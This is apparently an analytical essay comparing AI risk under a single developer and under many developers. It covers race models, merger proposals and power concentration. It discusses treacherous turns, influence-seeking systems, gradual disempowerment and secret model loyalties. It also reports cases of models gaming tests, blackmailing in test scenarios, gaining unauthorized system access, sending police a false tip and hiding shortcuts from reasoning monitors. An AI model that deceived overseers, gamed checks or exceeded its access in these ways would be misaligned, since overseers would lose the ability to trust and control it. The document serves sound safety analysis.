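People can't do all of the monitoring. The 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents sent in a few days would take one person more than ten months to read, at ten seconds each and without sleep. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect AI to do much of the monitoring. They also suggest that a group might be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can regulate what agents send to each other without understanding how any agent works internally. This advantage depends on the messages meaning what they appear to mean, so hidden signals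 would undermine it.

OpenAI could impose almost all of these defenses on its own 10,000 agents, and it says it isolated and monitored them. When agents have different owners, nobody automatically has that power. The operator of a large marketplace comes closest, since it could refuse entry to agents without verified owners and halt trading in an emergency, as stock exchanges do. But owners who dislike the rules can go to a more lenient marketplace or deal with one another directly. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay extra for certified agents. That seems likely when the customer bears the risk, as with an agent that handles the customer's own money, but much less likely when other people bear it.

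Pierucci and colleagues propose changing the agents' incentives with a "governance graph", a set of rules that specifies who may do what, what overseers can observe and the penalty for each violation. Overseers would enforce these rules while the agents are running. In the example of the two shops, each agent earns $500 a day by keeping its price at $20. If an overseer has a 10 percent chance of catching an agent on any given day, the fine has to be more than $5,000 to make this unprofitable. The overseer also needs the power to collect the fine from every seller, including one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers in another country.

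Only governments have powers like that, and only if enough of them cooperate to leave no safe havens. An authority that could halt any agent, whoever owned it, would have ultimate control over all of them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their plan needs some central enforcement, and they warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take control of that enforcement.

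## How alignment failures differ in the two cases

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days, and the problem mostly went away. Developers have corrected many alignment failures this way, by changing a model or the rules around it after something goes wrong in use. This works only if the first failure does limited damage, someone recognizes it as a failure, and the developer can still make changes. A single system that becomes powerful very quickly might leave no time for corrections. Many systems that become powerful gradually leave more time, but people may not agree that anything is wrong, or may be unable to stop it.

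### One system and no second try

*How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018) summarizes the disaster described in most early writing on AI risk. After a single system jumps far ahead, its developers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never intended. In the usual toy example, the owner of a paperclip factory asks for as many paperclips as possible, and the system takes over the world's resources to make them, with its designers unable to stop it.

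If a system gains great power before many people have used it, its developers would have to find its flaws mostly through their own tests. Suppose a flaw shows up in one conversation in 100,000. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A public service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 examples daily.

Tests are even less useful if the flaw appears only when the system has a real chance of escaping control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would get only one chance to align the first AI able to take over the world. Developers could learn a good deal from weaker systems, including any that tried to take over and failed. But they would still have to guess how a system would behave when it could succeed, and if they guessed wrong, nobody would be able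 to correct the mistake.

A hidden flaw would also be present in every copy of a model, because the copies all have the same weights. Under the same conditions, they would tend to go wrong in the same way. If a company hires a million people, a few may be dishonest, but their colleagues may report them. Copies of a model that the developer assigned to check the others could miss the flaw because they share it. If the model also did much of the work of building its successor, it might pass the flaw on.

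Garfinkel doubts that the paperclip story describes real AI development. In the story, the system becomes capable and then receives a goal, whereas developers today give a system feedback on its behavior while it is becoming capable. Machine learning also works well for tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognizing faces or flying a helicopter, so he sees no clear reason why human preferences should be impossible to learn.

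Garfinkel's argument makes a crude misunderstanding unlikely, and the behavior of language models largely supports it, because they understand ordinary requests well and would not take the factory owner so literally. But the argument does much less to rule out a system that understands its developers and only appears to share their aims while pursuing something else, such as a high score in training.

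Concentrated development can still allow a second try at alignment. A developer with no close rivals could improve its system slowly and let the public use each version for a year. The danger arises when a single leading system also gains power rapidly.

### Why gradual progress could leave room for correction

In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel gave three reasons to be more hopeful if AI improves gradually and many people use it along the way. Weaker systems should fail before stronger ones, and their failures should do less harm. Developers can test safety methods on these weaker systems and keep the methods that work. They can also use systems they already understand to help check new ones.

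*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, relies heavily on the last of these. Checking alignment research may be much easier than doing it. If so, a model too weak to be dangerous could help people align a slightly better one, which could help with the next. Large jumps in capability would break this chain, because the older model would be too far behind the new one to help much.

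The chain could also fail because errors accumulate. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of being aligned well enough to help with the next, ten generations in a row will succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Ordinary use should improve those odds by exposing some of the errors, but a reader of the essay doubted that people could judge a system's true abilities at all once it was smarter than they were.

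These reasons for hope depend more on gradual progress than on the number of developers. A lone developer that sold a series of slightly better models would learn many of the same lessons. With several developers, companies may also learn from another's failure in time, but a company can ignore the warning while its rivals act on it.

The usual objection is that a capable system might hide its flaws. An AI with aims that its developers would reject has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it, and only then act on those aims. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". The small failures might never happen before that, and each successful test would add to people's misplaced confidence in the system.

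Garfinkel replied that skill at deception should develop gradually too. Before any system can fool everyone, we should see weaker ones try to deceive people and sometimes get caught. This is a good reply if developers find out what caused each failed deception, but it is much weaker if they only train the system until they stop noticing deception, since that could also make the system better at deceiving them.

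### Good scores on the wrong goals

Gradual progress could go wrong in its own ways. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. Training an AI to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can score the result as easily.

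In Christiano's account, AI makes institutions much better at whatever they can measure. Companies raise profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces reduce complaints and reported crime, partly by hiding their own failures. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. But as the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this too, and they have to train that AI on something measurable. Human reasoning gradually loses influence over where society is heading.

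People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time. A country that tried to slow down might quickly fall behind others economically and militarily.

Small alignment failures are already common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely do things their developers didn't intend in order to score well. For example, they write a test's expected answers into their code instead of solving the problem, or play down faults in their own work.

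Christiano's critics reply that better AI should also make people better at spotting such failures. A voter could ask an AI whether a drop in reported crime was real. One reader thought partial success was unlikely to last, because people would either use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment and undo most of the damage, or lose the power to do so and then lose nearly everything. Christiano thinks people will most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The main question is whether anyone can train AI to explain honestly what people can't check for themselves. If developers reward explanations that people find convincing, they are again training the AI on a measurable substitute for what they want.

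The second half of Christiano's account is more violent. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would do well in training because good performance earns influence, and developers who favored systems that seemed honest would also favor ones that were good at pretending. At first these systems would make themselves useful. Eventually the world might depend on them so much that it couldn't recover if many failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, as some systems stopped cooperating and the disruption pushed others into conditions they weren't trained for.

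One objection is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they should try to prevent it and keep one another in check. One reply is the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves with little coordination. A breakdown of central authority can change everyone's incentives at the same time.

If takeoff is very fast, Christiano expects less of this to happen out in the world and the same basic problems to arise inside one AI laboratory. His account therefore also covers concentrated development, although many of the institutions and gradual changes it describes belong to the distributed case. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. People in such a world might be unable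 to tell an AI's good decisions from its bad ones, even without an elaborate plot against them.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, puts more of the blame on competition. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about a "production web". ("Multipolar" means having several centers of power.) In the first version, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

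The most automated companies make deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they can mine, build and manufacture almost anything without outside help. Software and robots replace their remaining workers, who receive generous payments. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can no longer follow events, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies keep expanding production until they use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

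In another version, engineering software comes first and management software later, but the outcome is the same. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person soon catches up, no matter who is at the front. Competitive pressure works in much the same way, because shutting down one company, or aligning its AI better, only leaves more customers for the others.

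Christiano objects that this outcome requires more than competition. An aligned company would also automate, trade and grow quickly, but it would use its wealth to provide the food and air its shareholders still wanted. Its AI chief executive could also tell the board where things were heading and help negotiate a way out. If the companies do none of this, Christiano suspects that their AI is misaligned in the ordinary sense.

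Critch replies that alignment is a matter of degree. If a process preserves people's intentions with a probability of 0.9999 at each step, and nobody corrects the errors along the way, the chance that it preserves them through a million steps is practically zero. Competition also discourages correction. At first the AI executive meets the board often to check what it wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

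How serious this is depends mostly on how much growth a company loses by keeping people in charge. Suppose one company grows by 20 percent a year, and another keeps people in charge and grows by 19 percent. After 50 years the second company is still about two-thirds as large as the first, with plenty of resources for looking after people. If human supervision instead cuts its growth to 10 percent, it ends up little more than 1 percent as large. Christiano thinks the necessary loss is very small, and Critch thinks it could be large during the early years, when companies are competing to automate. Critch seems more likely to be right about those years, because an AI that works a hundred times faster than its board loses a lot of time waiting for answers.

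### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people as well as they do now partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives ordinary people some power even when they have few formal rights.

AI could remove the need for human workers one job at a time. Employers switch to AI because it is cheaper. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. They can also run offices, armies and police forces with fewer people who might refuse an order. AI also produces more of what people read and watch. As people lose influence in one area, they lose it faster in others. For example, companies that don't need human workers have more money for lobbying, and the resulting laws can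 make it easier to replace workers elsewhere. No AI has to seek power or deceive anyone for this to happen, and each decision may look sensible to whoever makes it.

States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments can be less attentive to taxpayers, and many are. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that people could keep their power if they secured it while institutions still depended on them.

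The main objection is that people would still have votes and property, and AI advisers to warn them about what was happening. Pensioners do fairly well in rich democracies, although most no longer work. That is encouraging, but the governments that support them still depend on other people who work, and nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a government needs almost no one. AI advisers would help if people could trust them and could still act on their warnings, but many people who each get good advice may still fail to act together.

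Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise with either kind of development, since one company's AI could replace most workers just as a hundred companies' AIs could. But competition makes the process harder to stop, because an employer or country that keeps people in their jobs may lose out to one that doesn't.

### Whether separately controlled systems would fail together

Christiano and Critch describe worlds with many AI systems, and some people find the number reassuring. Barnett argues that one misaligned agent is unlikely to take over if many users control what AI systems do, because the usual takeover story requires most of the world's powerful AIs to act as a single agent. A system that drafts contracts for one person and a system that runs a warehouse for another have no obvious goal in common.

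This is true of the goals that users choose, but users don't choose everything about a system. For years the Japanese company Takata sold rival carmakers airbag parts that could explode, and more than a dozen brands had to recall tens of millions of cars. Drivers had no control over the airbag, even though they had full control over where they went. A flaw from training could spread through AI systems in the same way.

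Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be alike in how well aligned they are. Training a model costs far more than running it, so most organizations will use copies of another organization's model. Those that train their own will imitate what has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced AI to help build the next, which may inherit its faults. If Hubinger is right, the world will have mostly aligned systems or mostly misaligned ones, rather than a mixture in which aligned systems restrain misaligned ones.

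A critic answered that similar designs don't guarantee similar alignment, because developers fine-tune models on different data for different jobs. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a very general model would mostly determine which task it was doing, without changing whether it really cared about doing what people want. The critic also pointed out that people are very similar and still fight. Even two identical systems could conflict if each wanted good things for its own owner. This supports Barnett's view, but less so if the systems don't really care about their owners.

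There is good evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that models grading other models' answers favored those that resembled themselves.

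Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers seem plausible to anyone. The studies also measured mistakes, not hidden aims, and two models might get the same date wrong without sharing any tendency to deceive people. So the evidence supports Hubinger's claim that different developers' models resemble each other, but it is little help in judging whether they would be misaligned in the same way.

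Similarity between models is already a problem for anyone who uses several of them to check an answer, just as it is for layers of defense that all miss the same events. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that such a failure can look exactly like real agreement, because every model gives the same conclusion confidently and none flags a problem. Asking more models would make the people in charge more confident without exposing the error.

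Barnett is probably right that users' different purposes make a unified agent less likely. But many systems could fail together without forming one if they shared a flaw and an event triggered it in all of them.

Similar systems could also give less warning. A deceptive AI that expects a different model to replace it has a reason to act before it is ready, and people might then catch it. Hubinger argues that a deceptive AI can wait if its replacement will have the same aims. His critic still expected warnings from systems that overestimated their own abilities and from researchers who looked for deception, and developers have received both kinds.

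### Whether early warnings have come, and whether anyone used them

Researchers have found a lot of bad behavior in tests. In experiments by Anthropic, leading models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. In later case studies, agents altered records, hid a code change, and coached a person who was standing in for them. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This is roughly what Garfinkel hoped for, since the failures came early, did no real damage, and led to changes in training. However, a model that has stopped blackmailing people in a familiar test may still do something similar in an untested situation.

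In 2026 some failures reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed incidents from its own safety tests, and Anthropic then reviewed its records and found similar ones. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The incidents show that a simple human mistake can turn a test into a real intrusion, but they aren't a good guide to how the public versions behave, because testers had deliberately removed the models' normal cyber safeguards.

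Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the two companies responded by pausing some training, slowing some releases and giving certain models to selected partners first. Neither company stopped developing more capable models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic monitor that looks for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

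In October, Anthropic reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and bypassed restrictions on access to public data. One model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, falsely claiming to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic judged these actions less severe than earlier incidents and notified the agencies. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

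If progress is gradual, small failures like these should come first. They did limited harm, and the developer could still change its systems. One company's disclosure also led another to look for the same problem, which is an advantage of having more than one developer. But Anthropic reported the October cases only after months of attention to similar incidents, so it had not found everything at the first attempt. Keeping models off the internet during tests prevents accidents but doesn't make the models less inclined to get around restrictions.

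A mistake at Google shows how a developer could lose warning signs of a model's misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, which people read to find out what a model is doing. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had.

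Training punished the model for writing about shortcuts, so it wrote about them less, without needing a secret plan. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had already produced a similar effect on purpose at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, and it learned to hide its intentions while it kept cheating. This is a problem for Garfinkel's reply about deception, because clumsy attempts at deception are useful only while people can see them, and a penalty on written reasoning can hide bad behavior without stopping it. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to train a model's reasoning heavily in this way, and Google cites its own mistake as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes there. A developer under more pressure to release a model,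 or one that examined only the written reasoning, might have missed the mistake.

Christiano also warned in 2019 that developers who are good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and that it could take a medium-sized failure to persuade governments and companies to accept expensive precautions. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough that two companies changed how they run their tests and slowed some of their work, but neither was persuaded to stop.

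## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Suppose each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, and one such AI is enough. If their failures are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single developer. But if all five would fail for the same reason or not at all, the risk is 5 percent no matter how many there are. And if developers with aligned AI can use it to contain someone else's failure, having more of them could lower the risk. For example, if failures are independent and a catastrophe happens only when at least three of the five fail, the risk is about 0.1 percent.

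Having more developers creates more chances of failure, so containment has to work often enough to make up for them. If failures are independent, two developers are as safe as one when about half of all failures can be contained, and five are as safe as one when about 80 percent can. Containment also requires that failures not be too closely correlated, because developers whose AIs share a flaw have no aligned AI to contain the failures with. Strong correlation therefore removes the main benefit of having more developers, along with the main drawback, which is the extra chances of failure.

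Real developers are probably somewhere between full independence and full correlation. Their models make many of the same mistakes, but nobody knows whether they would share a serious hidden flaw. Someone who thinks the two extremes are equally likely would put the total risk at 14 percent, before allowing for containment.

The calculation also treats the 5 percent as fixed, although competition could change it. If five developers cut back on testing to keep up with one another, and each developer's risk rises to 10 percent, the total risk is 41 percent when their failures are independent. Even if the failures are fully correlated, the total is 10 percent, twice the risk from one careful developer.

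### How a race could make developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

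A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that team. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining number is how much capability can vary compared with safety. If it is 2, the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams counts twice as much as the gap between no safety and total safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with this number set to 2 and enmity set to 1.

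| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each team has less to lose by taking risks. Cutting safety makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those make up half of all cases when there are two evenly matched teams, but only a fifth when there are five.

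Teams' knowledge of where they stand in the race makes things worse, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a team that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being very cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a result that fits this.

The rule that fewer teams are safer has an exception. Suppose teams know only their own capability, capability counts five times as much as safety, and enmity is 0.5. The risk is then 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

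Armstrong and colleagues note that, unlike the teams in the model, real teams might dislike some rivals more than others and have only vague information about them. More importantly, the race ends with the winner's AI, and only that AI can cause a disaster. The model therefore doesn't cover cases where the second developer's AI also fails, or where it could contain the winner's. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas customers may prefer a more reliable product. In the later model from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but risk losing their own gains, which fits a faulty product better than an AI that takes over.

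*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. With enough firms, all of them race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Mergers improve outcomes under some of the conditions the paper considers, and limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can also help.

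### A speed limit compared with a merger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents another model, which allows a rough comparison between reducing the number of developers and making them all slow down. The model follows several labs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Going slower gives safety research time to reduce the danger, but gives rivals a better chance at a commercial prize.

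A lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over time) by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan's figures for three labs give about 8.3 percent, 7.5 points of which come from the contest for the prize. A rule that slowed all the labs equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so as a group they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

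| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add up to a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule with no such limit | 69 months | 6% |

Only the differences between the rows are informative, because the 75 percent is an assumption from someone else's scenario and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. Gan also assumes that the danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are, as if their failures were fully correlated. If each lab instead adds its own danger, the total still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated. The model omits foreign rivals and the possibility that one lab could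 contain another's failure.

Removing one of three labs helps much less than getting all three to slow down for as long as safety requires. If politics allows only a year's delay, though, slowing all three is only slightly better than removing one. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Gan also finds that labs would slow down if they all published their capability results immediately, since no lab could get ahead. But labs usually publish after a delay, and foreign rivals would read the results too.

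### One western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most thorough discussion of a merger. It considers what would happen if the US government merged all western AGI projects, or shut down all but the leading one. The paper concludes that it is very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate too much power.

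A merger would end the race between western companies, though teams inside the single project might still race each other. The race between companies may not have to be very harmful, because regulation could restrain it. Competition also has benefits for safety, since it leads companies to look for flaws in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and try to sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

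Having fewer American developers could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. It would also be politically difficult to pause a project that the government had justified as a way to beat China.

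The effect on information security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also be a more attractive target, so serious attacks might start earlier. It might also have so many staff and buildings that it would be harder to protect than several small projects. Forethought expects a merger to protect more against ordinary thieves than against China, which would have the skill and a very strong reason to keep trying.

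The authors are most confident that a merger would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI, since it wouldn't need good products to survive competition, so everyone else would have weaker systems. It would work more closely with the government, partly because a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but its leaders could go back on them once they had enough power. The authors hadn't seen a plan that seemed nearly strong enough to prevent this.

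They also reject the argument that a merger is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government could keep the leader from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. And governments can work closely with several companies, as they do with defense contractors.

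### Replies to the case against merging

One critic in the discussion of the essay compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are fatal, so more projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. The critic also thought attack was easier than defense, since an AI could release an engineered disease or threaten a few important people, while its opponents would have to protect everyone. If so, a safe AI built three months before a dangerous one wouldn't help much.

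The reply was that one good developer might make the rest safer. It could find a way to align very capable AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, which might make every developer more careful. On this view, five projects of which two have solved alignment are better than one project with a two in five chance of solving it. The critic answered that companies rarely give valuable secrets to competitors, and that customers might not be able to judge whether an alignment method worked. The defender of multiple projects conceded that fewer projects could be safer once AI could design weapons capable of destroying the world.

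The disagreement about containment from the start of this section seems to depend heavily on timing. As long as a failed AI can do only limited damage, several developers have time to learn from one another. Once a single failure could kill billions of people, each extra attempt is much harder to justify. But a merger doesn't necessarily reduce the number of attempts, because one project that trains five very different systems is still making five attempts.

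Another argument for merging is that thieves need to find only one weak project. If a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing a model from any given project, and the chances are independent, three projects give the thief an 88 percent chance of getting at least one. If the thief has to divide the same effort among the three, and the chance for each falls to 33 percent, the chance of getting at least one is still 70 percent. This is a good argument if the three models are about equally dangerous. It is weaker if the best-protected project is also well ahead, since the thief would then probably get an older model.

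Some readers thought the analysis left out the most important effect of merging, that it would slow AI down enormously. Their example was fusion power, where many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, but funders then concentrated on one type of reactor, the tokamak, and progress slowed. Someone replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and materials, so its difficulty may have caused the concentration, rather than the concentration causing the slow progress. The answer was that after the tokamak's supporters had won most of the money, hardly anyone could find out whether a cheaper design would work. The original Manhattan Project doesn't settle whether merging slows progress, because there was little existing work for it to merge.

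In AI, a merged project would start with a large advantage in hardware. Under the formula from Greenblatt discussed earlier, a project with five times the researchers and compute of each of five equal developers would improve its software five times as fast as any one of them. That forecast is too high, because the five already learn from one another and a huge organization would waste time. But bureaucracy would have to be very bad to cancel the whole gain. A merger would probably make it easier for the people in charge to slow down, without making them want to do so any more than before.

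If the merged project did go faster, it would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. One reader pointed out that a fair comparison would therefore be between projects with equally capable AI, not between projects at the same date. A merged project might have excellent security for its age and still be less ready than several slower companies would have been by the time they had equally capable AI.

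### How a developer's leaders could seize power

Alignment makes AI do what someone intends, but that person could be a would-be dictator. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse. An AI that reliably obeyed a developer's leaders could replace many of these people and would not refuse.

A single project would make such a takeover easier. Its leaders would have the only copy of the most capable AI, and no rival could use a comparable system to resist them. They might also give models a secret loyalty, so that a system the army relied on would side with the project's chief executive in a crisis. Forethought thinks this loyalty would probably be easier to hide because fewer outside experts could examine the models.

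The risk of concentrating development in one project depends partly on whether the project is private. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if an intelligence explosion is large enough. A company is the least likely to do so, since its own government starts out much stronger and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries might restrain it by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

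Power may also change the people who hold it. Most people behave reasonably well partly because others can criticize them, refuse to work with them or vote them out. The leaders of a project that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could ignore these pressures. Some critics compare such a project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who mean to use it for good. The project would also attract people who already wanted power. If there were two or three projects, each would have some reason to expose the others' abuses, though they might also agree to share power among themselves.

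In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that tyranny by the people who own AI might not be much better than losing control to AI, and regards competition policy as one of the main defenses. A few companies could come to control much of the economy and turn that into political power, though this would be harder if rivals could catch up cheaply. Carvalho also describes two dangers that don't depend on the cost of catching up: elites might stop supporting democratic institutions once they no longer needed workers, and people might put less effort into learning skills that AI already has.

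The dangers of people using AI to stage a coup and of AI taking power for itself can add to each other. A reader of the 2025 work *AI-enabled coups* observed that people who used AI to overthrow a government would have to trust it with enormous power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI was misaligned, they would have made its takeover much easier. Some people worry much less about coups because they expect AI to take power for itself, in which case it wouldn't matter who gave it orders.

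Weighing these dangers requires numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a merger lowered the risk of an AI takeover from 10 to 7 percent but raised the risk of a human takeover from 2 to 6 percent. The merger would be worthwhile only if a human dictatorship was less than three-quarters as bad as an AI takeover. The 2024 essay puts the risk from misalignment below 10 percent and says that a higher figure could change its conclusion.

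### Proposals to merge or share development

Several proposals would put AI development under public control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't own it. A government that nationalized the companies could keep them separate and let them compete, but it would have the final say over all of them. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticizes the use of nuclear weapons as a model for AI policy.

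*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends ways to make a single project safer if a government decides to create one. The project would have internal auditors and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage, separate from the people who manage that risk. It would also prepare for theft of its model weights, foreign attacks and attempts by insiders to seize power. These measures would help honest leaders notice problems, but leaders who wanted power themselves could ignore or replace the auditors.

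*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that countries should cooperate rather than race, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe and might not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. The most detailed plan for such cooperation is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It follows the example of Intelsat, an organization that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier AI training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI.

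The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Releasing a model or changing the goals that developers train it to pursue would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. Half the data centers would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centers down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the model.

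This plan would protect better than a purely American project against one country seizing control, provided that the shutdown switches still worked after someone had decided to break the agreement. It could also speed up AI at first, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise do. The author accepts this in return for a lead that would let the project slow down later. Forethought describes the plan as tentative, and its author doesn't currently intend to develop it further.

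*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes keeping development in one or more companies and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. Governments would set rules for responsible development, companies would strengthen their internal governance, and investors would get some protection against expropriation. This would be easier to start quickly than a new international organization. But it would spread profits more widely than power, because people who can't afford shares would get no vote and a government could still take over a company within its borders.

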